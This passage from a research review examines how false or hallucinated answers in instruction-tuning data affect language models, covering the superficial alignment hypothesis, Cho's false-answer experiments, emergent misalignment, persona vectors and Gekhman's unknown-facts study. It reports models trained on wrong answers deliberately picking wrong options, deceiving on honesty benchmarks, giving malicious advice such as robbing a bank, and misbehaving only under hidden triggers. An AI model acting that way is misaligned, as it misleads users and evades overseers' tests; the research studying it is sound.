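So they asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. The small model's accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, then to 14%, 12% and finally 8% when all of them were. The untuned model scored 12%, so tuning on only flawed solutions was worse than not tuning at all. All the mixtures had about the same loss at the start, a rough sign that they were similar in form. The fall in accuracy is the clearest evidence in these experiments against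 the claim that errors hardly matter. Truth also mattered a lot in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number from a few given ones. The same small model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that training on all 1,000 collected solutions gave 50.0% on the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 43.3% for the 421 correct ones alone. But the full set was more than twice as large, and the filter mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems, so correctness wasn't the only difference.

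Reasoning examples are also unusually favorable to this view. A method such as splitting a problem into cases is useful even when one attempt goes wrong, and the trained model can redo the arithmetic itself, but it can't work out a person's date of birth.

### Good form with weak facts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, agree that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, but they question the premise that a good style is harmless. They tuned LLaMA on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before tuning and up to 81% after. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

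The models' tone improved, but their accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7B model and from 20% to 15% for the 13B model. ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Answers that sound equally sure whether or not they are right are arguably worse than clumsy ones, because the reader loses a warning sign of errors.

The drop in accuracy may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match with a reference answer and a chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the training data conflicts with the benchmarks. When they instead trained the 7B model on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test, it scored 22%. Some of that gain could come from practice in giving short answers.

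The experiment shows that fairly good examples fail to make a model more knowledgeable, which Zhou and colleagues would expect. It doesn't show that false examples do harm, because ChatGPT's answers were probably more accurate than anything LLaMA could have written.

The crowd workers' ratings are a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because much of its evidence consists of such ratings. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new math problems, and the math copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers with the same prompt that Zhou and colleagues used, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time. If a judge can prefer the worse model by such a margin, then LIMA's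 success with crowd workers and the 43% win rates of Hewitt and colleagues show mainly that the models had learned to write the kind of answer people like.

### False claims copied from the examples

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, dispute the premise that tuning does not change a model's facts. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. Four experts marked false or irrelevant phrases in the tuned models' answers, then looked for the same phrases in the training data and judged whether each one came from an example about a similar concept. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases to the training data for models with full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% of 500 for LoRA.

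In one case, a model asked for the largest and shortest words in English took part of its answer from a training example about the longest basketball tournament and part from one about the smallest atom. Such copying can produce false answers even when the training examples are true, because a true statement about basketball becomes false in an answer about words. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same copying with every dataset they used, whatever its quality, so deleting false answers from the data would not stop it.

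The experts could have found some of these matches by chance, since a large dataset contains many common phrases. The much lower figure for LoRA suggests that chance isn't the main explanation. But both figures are shares of the hallucinated phrases, so they don't measure how often either kind of model hallucinated.

The hypothesis looks much stronger for LoRA. The tuned model's token choices differed from the base model's mainly at the start of each sentence. GPT-4 also rated answers more factual after LoRA tuning on 1,000 examples than after full fine-tuning on 326,000. The difference could partly come from the training settings. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, whereas Li and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for LoRA, so Ghosh and colleagues' LoRA models may have changed less. FANNO's students were also trained with LoRA, and full fine-tuning on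 the same fabricated answers might have done more damage.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the effect of manner. They had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers by removing extra information, then fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. The resulting model's answers had less depth than those of a model trained on the original LIMA, but scored higher on factuality and helpfulness. In the published examples, the model trained on the long answers often began correctly, then filled out the usual length with made-up information. These results contradict the premise that manner doesn't lead to false claims. GPT-4 may have removed some errors along with the extra detail, but nothing suggests that the original answers were especially inaccurate.

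### Later tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a small number of examples is enough. Formatting errors in Llama 3's math answers had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number grew to several thousand. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly concludes from a short survey of such work that chat style is largely superficial in this sense and reasoning may be less so.

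In an experiment more relevant to false answers, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about them correctly. After fine-tuning on the same questions and their answers, it answered 65% correctly. It also improved from 12% to 37% on questions that required a further step, such as naming the artist's father. So fine-tuning can teach a model true answers, and presumably false ones too. But the training set contained only these events, and a stray error among thousands of unrelated examples might have less effect.

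Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by making it more precise. They ask how much information one has to add to a model before it can do a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here *T* is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's parameters and *P* a program that can use the model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or additional parameters, and the measure is its length in bits. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many difficult tasks.

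Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pretrained models, none of which solved more than 30% of grade-school math problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. They accept that the last few percentage points may need far more information, which is how they reconcile their result with the steady improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

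This strongly supports the premise that pretraining supplies most of what a tuned model can do. It doesn't show that the harm from errors is limited, because a false fact is also very short. Picking one wrong city from a list of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. The definition also concerns the shortest program that works, but a real instruction-tuning dataset is far longer and has plenty of room for both a new style of answering and many false claims.

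## The view that false answers teach a model to answer falsely

A model presumably picks up more falsehood in training when more of its example answers are false. In *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, Cho (2024) varied the share of false answers using the Falsity-Controllable dataset, which has about 20,000 items from nine existing datasets on school science, common sense, reasoning and programming. Seven of the nine consist of multiple-choice questions. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation supporting the right option and another supporting a wrong option that Cho picked at random. ChatGPT had to rewrite any false explanation that mentioned the right answer. Programming tasks have no options, so their false answers were solutions to other tasks.

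Cho trained the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 1 and LLaMA 2 on data in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the answers were false, and tested them on 16 benchmarks. Answers that were false in the 25% set were also false in every set with a higher share, which reduces the influence of chance in choosing the items.

| False answers in training | LLaMA 2, average | LLaMA 2, HellaSwag | LLaMA 2, MMLU | LLaMA 1, MMLU |
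|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 56.23 | 80.81 | 55.05 | 45.72 |
| 0% | 57.00 | 78.40 | 57.49 | 53.00 |
| 25% | 55.80 | 78.29 | 54.41 | 49.97 |
| 50% | 54.11 | 77.89 | 52.73 | 48.06 |
| 75% | 51.08 | 78.52 | 49.28 | 39.39 |
| 100% | 45.70 | 77.76 | 19.74 | 26.45 |

LLaMA 2's average score fell with each increase in the share of false answers, so false answers do harm, but the harm is small while most answers are true. With 25% false answers, the model scored 1.2 points lower than with no false answers and only 0.4 points lower than without any tuning.

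On MMLU, going from 0 to 75% false answers cost LLaMA 2 about 8 points, and going from 75 to 100% cost another 30. The way Cho chose the false options may explain the sudden drop. Take a question with four options. If 75% of the answers are false, each of the three wrong options is the training answer 25% of the time, and so is the right one. The data then gives the model no reason to prefer the right option or to avoid it. If all the answers are false, the right option never appears, and the loss is lowest for a model that recognizes it and picks something else. (Some of the datasets have more or fewer than four options, so this is only approximate.)

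### Scoring worse than chance

LLaMA 2's score of 19.74 is evidence that the model still had its knowledge. A model that had lost it would score about 25 by guessing. To score reliably lower than that, a model has to identify at least some of the right options and avoid them.

A rough calculation shows how far this went. The model trained on true answers scored 57.5, which is what it would score if it knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If the model trained on false answers had known the same share, but avoided the right option whenever it knew the answer and guessed otherwise, it would have scored about 14. Its actual score was about halfway between 14 and the score expected from guessing every answer.

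Replies that the scoring program couldn't read would also push a score below 25, and Cho doesn't say how many there were. But in the published examples, the model does seem to be avoiding correct answers. Asked which planet humans live on, it chose the Sun over the Earth, because the Sun "provides heat and light to the Earth". It recommended that a sick person visit an engineer. Cho describes this as intentional lying, but a simpler description is that the model learned to pick a wrong option and argue for it. It did this even though each MMLU prompt included five solved examples, presumably with correct answers.

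LLaMA 1 ended up close to chance. Cho concludes that more capable models are more sensitive to false data. Two models are weak evidence, but the idea makes sense, since a model can only avoid an answer it recognizes.

HellaSwag scores hardly changed. OpenBookQA and WinoGrande scores fell by only 2.0 and 4.7 points as the share of false answers rose from 0 to 100%, even though both benchmarks supplied some of the training questions. One possible reason is that evaluators often score these benchmarks by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which is a different task from choosing a lettered option and defending it. If so, LLaMA 2 learned to answer multiple-choice questions falsely without losing its general ability to judge what is plausible.

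Cho also retrained the fully corrupted LLaMA 2 on the true answers. The model regained most of its lost performance on most benchmarks, but didn't match a model trained only on true answers. The recovery fits the idea that the knowledge was still there. The remaining gap could be lasting damage, but Cho doesn't report repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much of it is chance.

### Consistent and scattered errors

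A model can learn "choose a wrong option" from the fully false dataset because the rule fits every item, while scattered errors follow no such rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this matters by training small models from scratch on math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem, and in others the errors were random.

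Krestnikov then measured how the trained model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. The sum in the denominator matters because the correct solution can be more probable than any single wrong one even when the model has no preference for the truth. If random errors can take ten forms, for example, such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper because they depended on comparisons with single wrong solutions.

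In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with a consistent false rule, which is about what a model with no preference would score. The difference persisted in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, where the share was roughly 55 to 57% with random errors and 49 to 51% with a consistent false rule. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, they solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones.

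In another version, one digit of the problem determined which of ten adjustments produced the wrong result. The larger models could learn this pattern, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43 and 45%. So errors that the model can predict can do more harm than random ones, even if they don't all follow one rule.

These models started with no knowledge and saw as many false solutions as true ones, so the percentages don't carry over to instruction tuning. Krestnikov has no explanation for one exception, a simple false rule for multiplication, where the correct solution was still favored, with a share of 55.6%.

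Most ordinary hallucinated answers are of the scattered kind, and they are mixed with many true ones. The student can't reduce its loss by systematically avoiding the truth, because that would make the true answers less probable. So it should not end up like Cho's fully corrupted LLaMA 2, even if a fairly large share of its training answers contain errors.

But some hallucinations are consistent, such as common misconceptions. A teacher's errors may also cluster around predictable topics, such as recent events or little-known people, much as a digit determined the error in Krestnikov's data. And a teacher that always gives an answer, even when it lacks the knowledge, is consistent in that respect. A student can also learn this habit from true answers if they go beyond what it knows.

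### Wrong advice and malicious behavior

Cho's model gave false answers to questions on subjects that its training data didn't cover. More recent work has found that false answers can also affect behavior that has little to do with facts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment.

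In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed that bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o answered each request three times, once correctly, once with an obvious error and once with a subtle one. The researchers then trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked them 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

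All of the incorrect sets produced misaligned models, and none of the correct ones did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also occurs in models from developers other than OpenAI. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B gave aligned replies to the test questions more than 95% of the time. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its replies were misaligned.

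Wang and colleagues attribute this to the characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Some of the people in its training text give terrible advice, and many of them are also cruel or dishonest. When a model is then trained on answers that give terrible advice, the easiest way to make those answers more probable may be to write like such a person in general, including the cruelty or dishonesty. To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which was most active on text by or about morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

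*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on wrong answers makes a model dishonest, which is more relevant to hallucinated answers than whether it makes a model express a wish to rule the world. The paper used the MASK benchmark, which takes a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then puts the model in a situation with a reason to lie, such as selling a faulty product. On one part of the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 for honesty after training on correct medical answers and 38.0 after training on wrong ones. Wrong math solutions lowered the score from 56.9 to 34.3, but raised it on another part of the test.

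### How much wrong advice it takes

Every training answer in these experiments was wrong, as in Cho's most extreme condition. Mixtures of right and wrong answers are closer to real instruction data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with five different shares of wrong answers. The table shows how often a judge model rated GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as dangerous after training on legal data, and how often GPT-4o gave malicious replies to unrelated questions after training on financial data.

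| Wrong answers in training | Dangerous legal answers (obvious errors) | Malicious replies (obvious financial errors) | Malicious replies (subtle financial errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 22.5% | 38.9% |
| 75% | 37% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with Cho's MMLU scores, most of the harm occurred when a large majority of the answers were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, 10 to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but the results section describes the effect of such amounts as insignificant, and the tables support the results section. The table of malicious replies for health repeats the financial figures exactly, so it provides no separate evidence.

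Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was already mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice it was trained on contained subtle errors, whereas for insecure code it took 75%. In both cases, the feature for questionable characters became more active at 5%, before the model's replies changed.

Hu and colleagues used the data most like an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset, mixing wrong medical answers into 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. When 1% of the answers were wrong, or about 100, Qwen2.5 7B scored 25% lower for honesty than the untuned model, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8% lower. General ability barely changed. Even with 20% wrong answers, Llama's MMLU score was 69.5, compared with 69.8 with none.

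On a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, Hu and colleagues got much less regular results. Llama deceived in 25.7% of cases with no wrong answers in the mix, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% wrong answers, but untuned Qwen also deceived in 21.7% of cases. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 180 cases, so Qwen's rise amounts to seven replies. The claim that 1 or 2% is enough therefore depends mostly on the MASK result.

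Standard tests can also miss the effect when the training data mixes harmful and harmless examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's replies to the usual questions were misaligned. But when it was instructed to format its answers as Python strings, 25.0% were misaligned. With the same instruction, a mixture with only 20% insecure code still led to 22.3% misaligned replies.

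Training on recipes produced a similar pattern when the fish dishes contained poison and the other dishes were fine. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o did as well on TruthfulQA as before and gave no misaligned replies to the usual questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the replies were misaligned. So harmless examples may teach a model when to misbehave, without removing the misbehavior. If the same is true of false answers, a model trained on data with errors mainly in one subject might pass a general test and still be unreliable on that subject.

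Further training on good data seems to help, but it has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, it gave almost no misaligned replies. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such a model could still misbehave on prompts that resembled code, even after 10,000 good examples.

### Deliberate errors and honest mistakes

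The errors in this work were deliberate, which is an important objection to applying it to hallucinated answers. The researchers told a model to write wrong answers, and those answers may carry traces of that instruction, such as a sarcastic or malicious tone. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this objection by also training OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers and gave it no examples to imitate. It became misaligned too. But that reward still favored being wrong every time, which no honest source of answers would do.

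Wang and colleagues also tested mistakes people had made naturally, including about 5,000 poor answers to math questions and 6,000 insecure functions from real software. Some of the models gave misaligned replies, but these models were also partly incoherent, and training on good human answers had nearly the same effect. Models that remained coherent gave misaligned replies less than 1% of the time. The feature for questionable characters was hardly active. They conclude that this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment, though they don't rule out that human errors can cause emergent misalignment.

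That is probably the best evidence that ordinary mistakes don't make a model malicious. It is weaker evidence on whether they make a model inaccurate, because the test questions were about harmful intentions. Only the math set directly represents wrong answers, since the researchers chose the bad examples from a broader question-and-answer collection for other defects, such as missing context.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, suggest a reason for the difference between deliberate errors and honest mistakes. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers with no harmful content about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer was Madrid, and an extremely wrong one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on mildly wrong math solutions, 4% of the model's replies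 to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most extreme ones. The less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another.

The trained model stated falsehoods when it wrote freely, but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Cho's LLaMA 2 did the reverse on MMLU, probably because Cho had trained it on multiple-choice questions. In both cases, the model seems to have kept the true answer but learned to give a different one.

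Extremely wrong answers are also absurd, so the correlation with belief could partly reflect their tone. A second experiment in the paper is more convincing because it holds the false claim constant. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues took 12 facts from the news and produced two sets of answers asserting the same false version of each. They simply told the model writing the first set to assert the falsehood, but for the second set they gave it a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Models trained on either set repeated the false claim, but for 11 of the 12 facts, those trained on the story-based answers were less misaligned.

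Villegas-Suarez and colleagues estimated what the trained models believed using a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. Among the models trained on the instructed answers, those that still believed the true fact more strongly were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. Twelve facts is a small sample, and the two sets of answers differed in wording as well as in believability, but the result suggests that the misalignment comes from training a model to contradict what it believes.

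If that is right, a typical hallucinated answer should do little harm of this kind. An invented date or plugin is plausible, and a student model about as capable as its teacher has usually learned nothing that contradicts it. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, models did better when trained on their own wrong answers than on corrections, which fits this view. The risk would be greater when a weak teacher writes answers for a stronger student that can recognize the mistakes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test facts that the model had never learned, so their results don't show whether answers beyond a model's knowledge cause a different kind of harm.

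### Persona vectors and the hallucination direction

If false answers change a model's character, it might be possible to predict the change before training. Persona vectors, a method from Anthropic that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to do this. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, then to suppress it, and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) in both cases. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a direction associated with the trait. The original work found directions for three traits, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists as evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

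To predict the effect of a dataset, one compares its answers with the answers the model would have written itself. Lambert calls the result the projection difference. In symbols, averaged over *n* examples, it is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *v* is the persona vector, *a* is the model's average activation over an answer, *y* is the training answer to request *x*, and *ŷ* is the model's own answer. Suppose the training answers average 3.1 along the hallucination direction and the model's own answers average 1.9. The difference is 1.2, which suggests that training on this data will make the model hallucinate more. One can also compute the difference for each example and remove the examples where it is largest.

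According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, the original work found a strong correlation between how far training moved a model along one of these directions and how strongly the model then showed the trait. It also found that training on math problems with invalid solutions made models more evil, an early sign that harmless false answers could have such effects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared persona vectors with random directions, though it did not test the hallucination vector. Pushing a model's activations in a random direction had almost no effect on the traits tested, while the persona vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger, so they do capture something specific.

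The hallucination vector seems better at detecting false answers than at predicting their effect on a model trained on them. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied it to their 12 facts, both sets of false answers scored higher than matching sets of true ones by similar amounts, even though one of the false sets caused more misalignment than the other. The vector is still useful for finding false answers, since Llama Guard, a standard filter for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of the answers in any of these false sets.

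Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether the vector can prevent the damage. They trained three chat models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on data that exhibits either hallucination or sycophancy. Training raised the rates at which the models showed these traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The researchers then repeated the training while adding the vector to the models' activations. In principle, the model then doesn't need to learn the trait to fit the data, and developers can remove the vector after training.

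This did not work very well for hallucination. At the strongest setting, the models still hallucinated at rates of 70 to 95%. The supposed hallucination direction had a much larger effect on compliance with harmful requests, which fell from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 7B, for example.

The same experiment also suggests that hallucinated answers can teach a model to comply with harmful requests, not only to answer falsely. Without the vector, models trained on the hallucination data complied with 61 to 91% of the harmful requests, compared with 8 to 48% for models trained on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once and don't report compliance before training, so it's unclear how much of this compliance the hallucinated answers caused. Plausibly, a model trained to invent an answer whenever it lacks one becomes less inclined to decline any request, including those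 it should refuse.

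## The view that answers beyond the model's knowledge cause hallucination

John Schulman explained in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarized, how even true answers can teach a model to make things up. He compared a base model to a store of linked facts, and instruction tuning to learning a function that reads answers out of the store. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars*, the base model has almost certainly stored the answer, "sci-fi", so the example teaches it to output a stored fact. If another question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model never stored the answer, *Solo*, the function has nothing to read out. The loss still falls when the model produces a title, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the fact.

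*Solo* is the correct answer, so checking the data for errors wouldn't remove this example. A model that has stored the title learns from it to recall, while one that hasn't learns to guess. An accurate dataset can therefore suit a large model but harm a small one. If the example answer is instead "I don't know", a model that has stored the title learns to withhold it. People who write training answers usually can't tell what the model has stored, and Schulman saw the same problem when another model writes them. He predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, using an approach like Alpaca's, would hallucinate more.

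Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already described the problem in terms of probability. Let *x* be an answer and *h* the information that its writer had but the model lacks. A model that imitates the writer as well as it can will give the answer with probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This is equivalent to picking *h* at random, weighted by how plausible each possibility seems, and then answering as if it were certain. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three titles for the Han Solo film. The best imitation gives the first title 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%, always in the same assured tone. It never includes "I don't know", because the writer knew the title and had no reason to write that.

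In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) wrote that a model might learn either of two things from such an example. It might memorize this one title, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it might learn to make things up when answering other questions too. One skeptical reader of the essay argued that if training adjusts all of a model's parameters, it also updates the store of facts, so the model may simply learn the title. Another pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in which instruction tuning reduced hallucination. But those results concerned tasks like summarization, where the facts come with the request.

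### Sorting facts by what a model knows

To test the argument, researchers must find out which training answers a model already knows. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) estimated this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that covers simple facts such as where a place is or who founded a company.

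The researchers gave the model each question in ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt, they recorded one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step, and 16 randomly sampled answers. This produced 170 answers per question and over 15 million for the whole dataset. They used these answers to sort each fact into one of four categories.

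| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 random answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

One question is about the capital of Toledo District in Belize. The correct answer is Punta Gorda, but the model's greedy answers also included Belmopan, the national capital. The paper doesn't give the full count, but if three of the ten greedy answers were Punta Gorda, the fact is MaybeKnown. If all ten had been wrong but five of the 160 random answers had been Punta Gorda, it would be WeaklyKnown. If none of the 170 answers had been correct, it would be Unknown, like the location of a place called Benedict. The model's answers for Benedict included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas,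 but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some correct answers that were worded differently counted as wrong. When they read 100 answers that didn't match, they found that 90 were wrong. Later results also supported the Unknown category, since the tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, whatever their training data.

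### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then trained PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions, with the share of Unknown facts ranging from none to all. The answers were real facts, so false answers can't explain any harm. The researchers considered using invented facts but decided against it because teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London, for example, would overwrite something it knows instead of adding something new.

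Training adjusted all the parameters and ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model could reproduce every training answer. The test questions were about other people, places and works, so the model could learn almost nothing about them from the training data. A drop in accuracy therefore meant that the model now gave wrong answers to some questions it could have answered correctly before.

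The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Up to then, a model trained without the unknown examples did about equally well. After the peak, accuracy fell as the model learned the remaining unknown facts, dropping from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were unknown. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy over the same period.

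The relationship was close to linear. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this equation to accuracies measured after each epoch:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* and *U* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the size of the training set. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, which matches the measured drop. The equation explained 86% of the variation in accuracy.

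Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on seven kinds of questions absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds it included. For example, a model that had learned the locations of unfamiliar places became worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without relying on its knowledge.

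That is plausible, but the results don't fit the original argument perfectly. Goldberg expected memorizing an unknown answer to be harmless, whereas here the harm grew as the model memorized more of them. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the habit that Schulman described, because a model that guesses when it knows nothing gets the same score as one that admits ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured the loss of correct answers that the base model could give. Either a habit of guessing or damage to stored facts could cause this loss. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and they favor an explanation based on damage to stored facts.

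### The value of half-known facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the best training data consists of facts that the model knows perfectly, as one might expect if unknown examples are harmful. They trained on one category at a time, always with the same number of examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best epoch and then after all 50.

| Training examples | All questions, best epoch | All questions, epoch 50 | HighlyKnown questions, epoch 50 | MaybeKnown questions, epoch 50 |
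|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. Training on WeaklyKnown examples caused similar but milder damage, so the harm seems to increase gradually as the model's knowledge of the facts gets weaker.

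MaybeKnown examples gave the best results overall. Compared with HighlyKnown examples, they raised accuracy on MaybeKnown questions by almost 10 points and barely lowered it on HighlyKnown questions. A likely reason is that the model already ranks the correct answer to a HighlyKnown example first, so it has little to learn. With a MaybeKnown example, training has to raise Punta Gorda above Belmopan, which may also help the model pick the right answer in other uncertain cases. A filter that kept only the facts a model knows perfectly would therefore remove some of the most useful examples.

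These results also count against the view that only the form of an answer matters. The training sets all had the same format, the same mix of question types, and short, correct answers. Yet the accuracy of the resulting models ranged from 37.5% to 43.6% at the best epoch and from 25.8% to 43.2% at the end of training.

### How a model guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the guesses themselves. They suggest that a model can reduce its loss on questions it can't answer by learning what kind of answer such questions tend to have. They call this a "blind guess" and define it as the one distribution of answers, identical for every question, that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples:

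$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here *s* is the training answer and *L* the loss. In instruction tuning, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a tuned model would default to this guess on any new question it couldn't answer.

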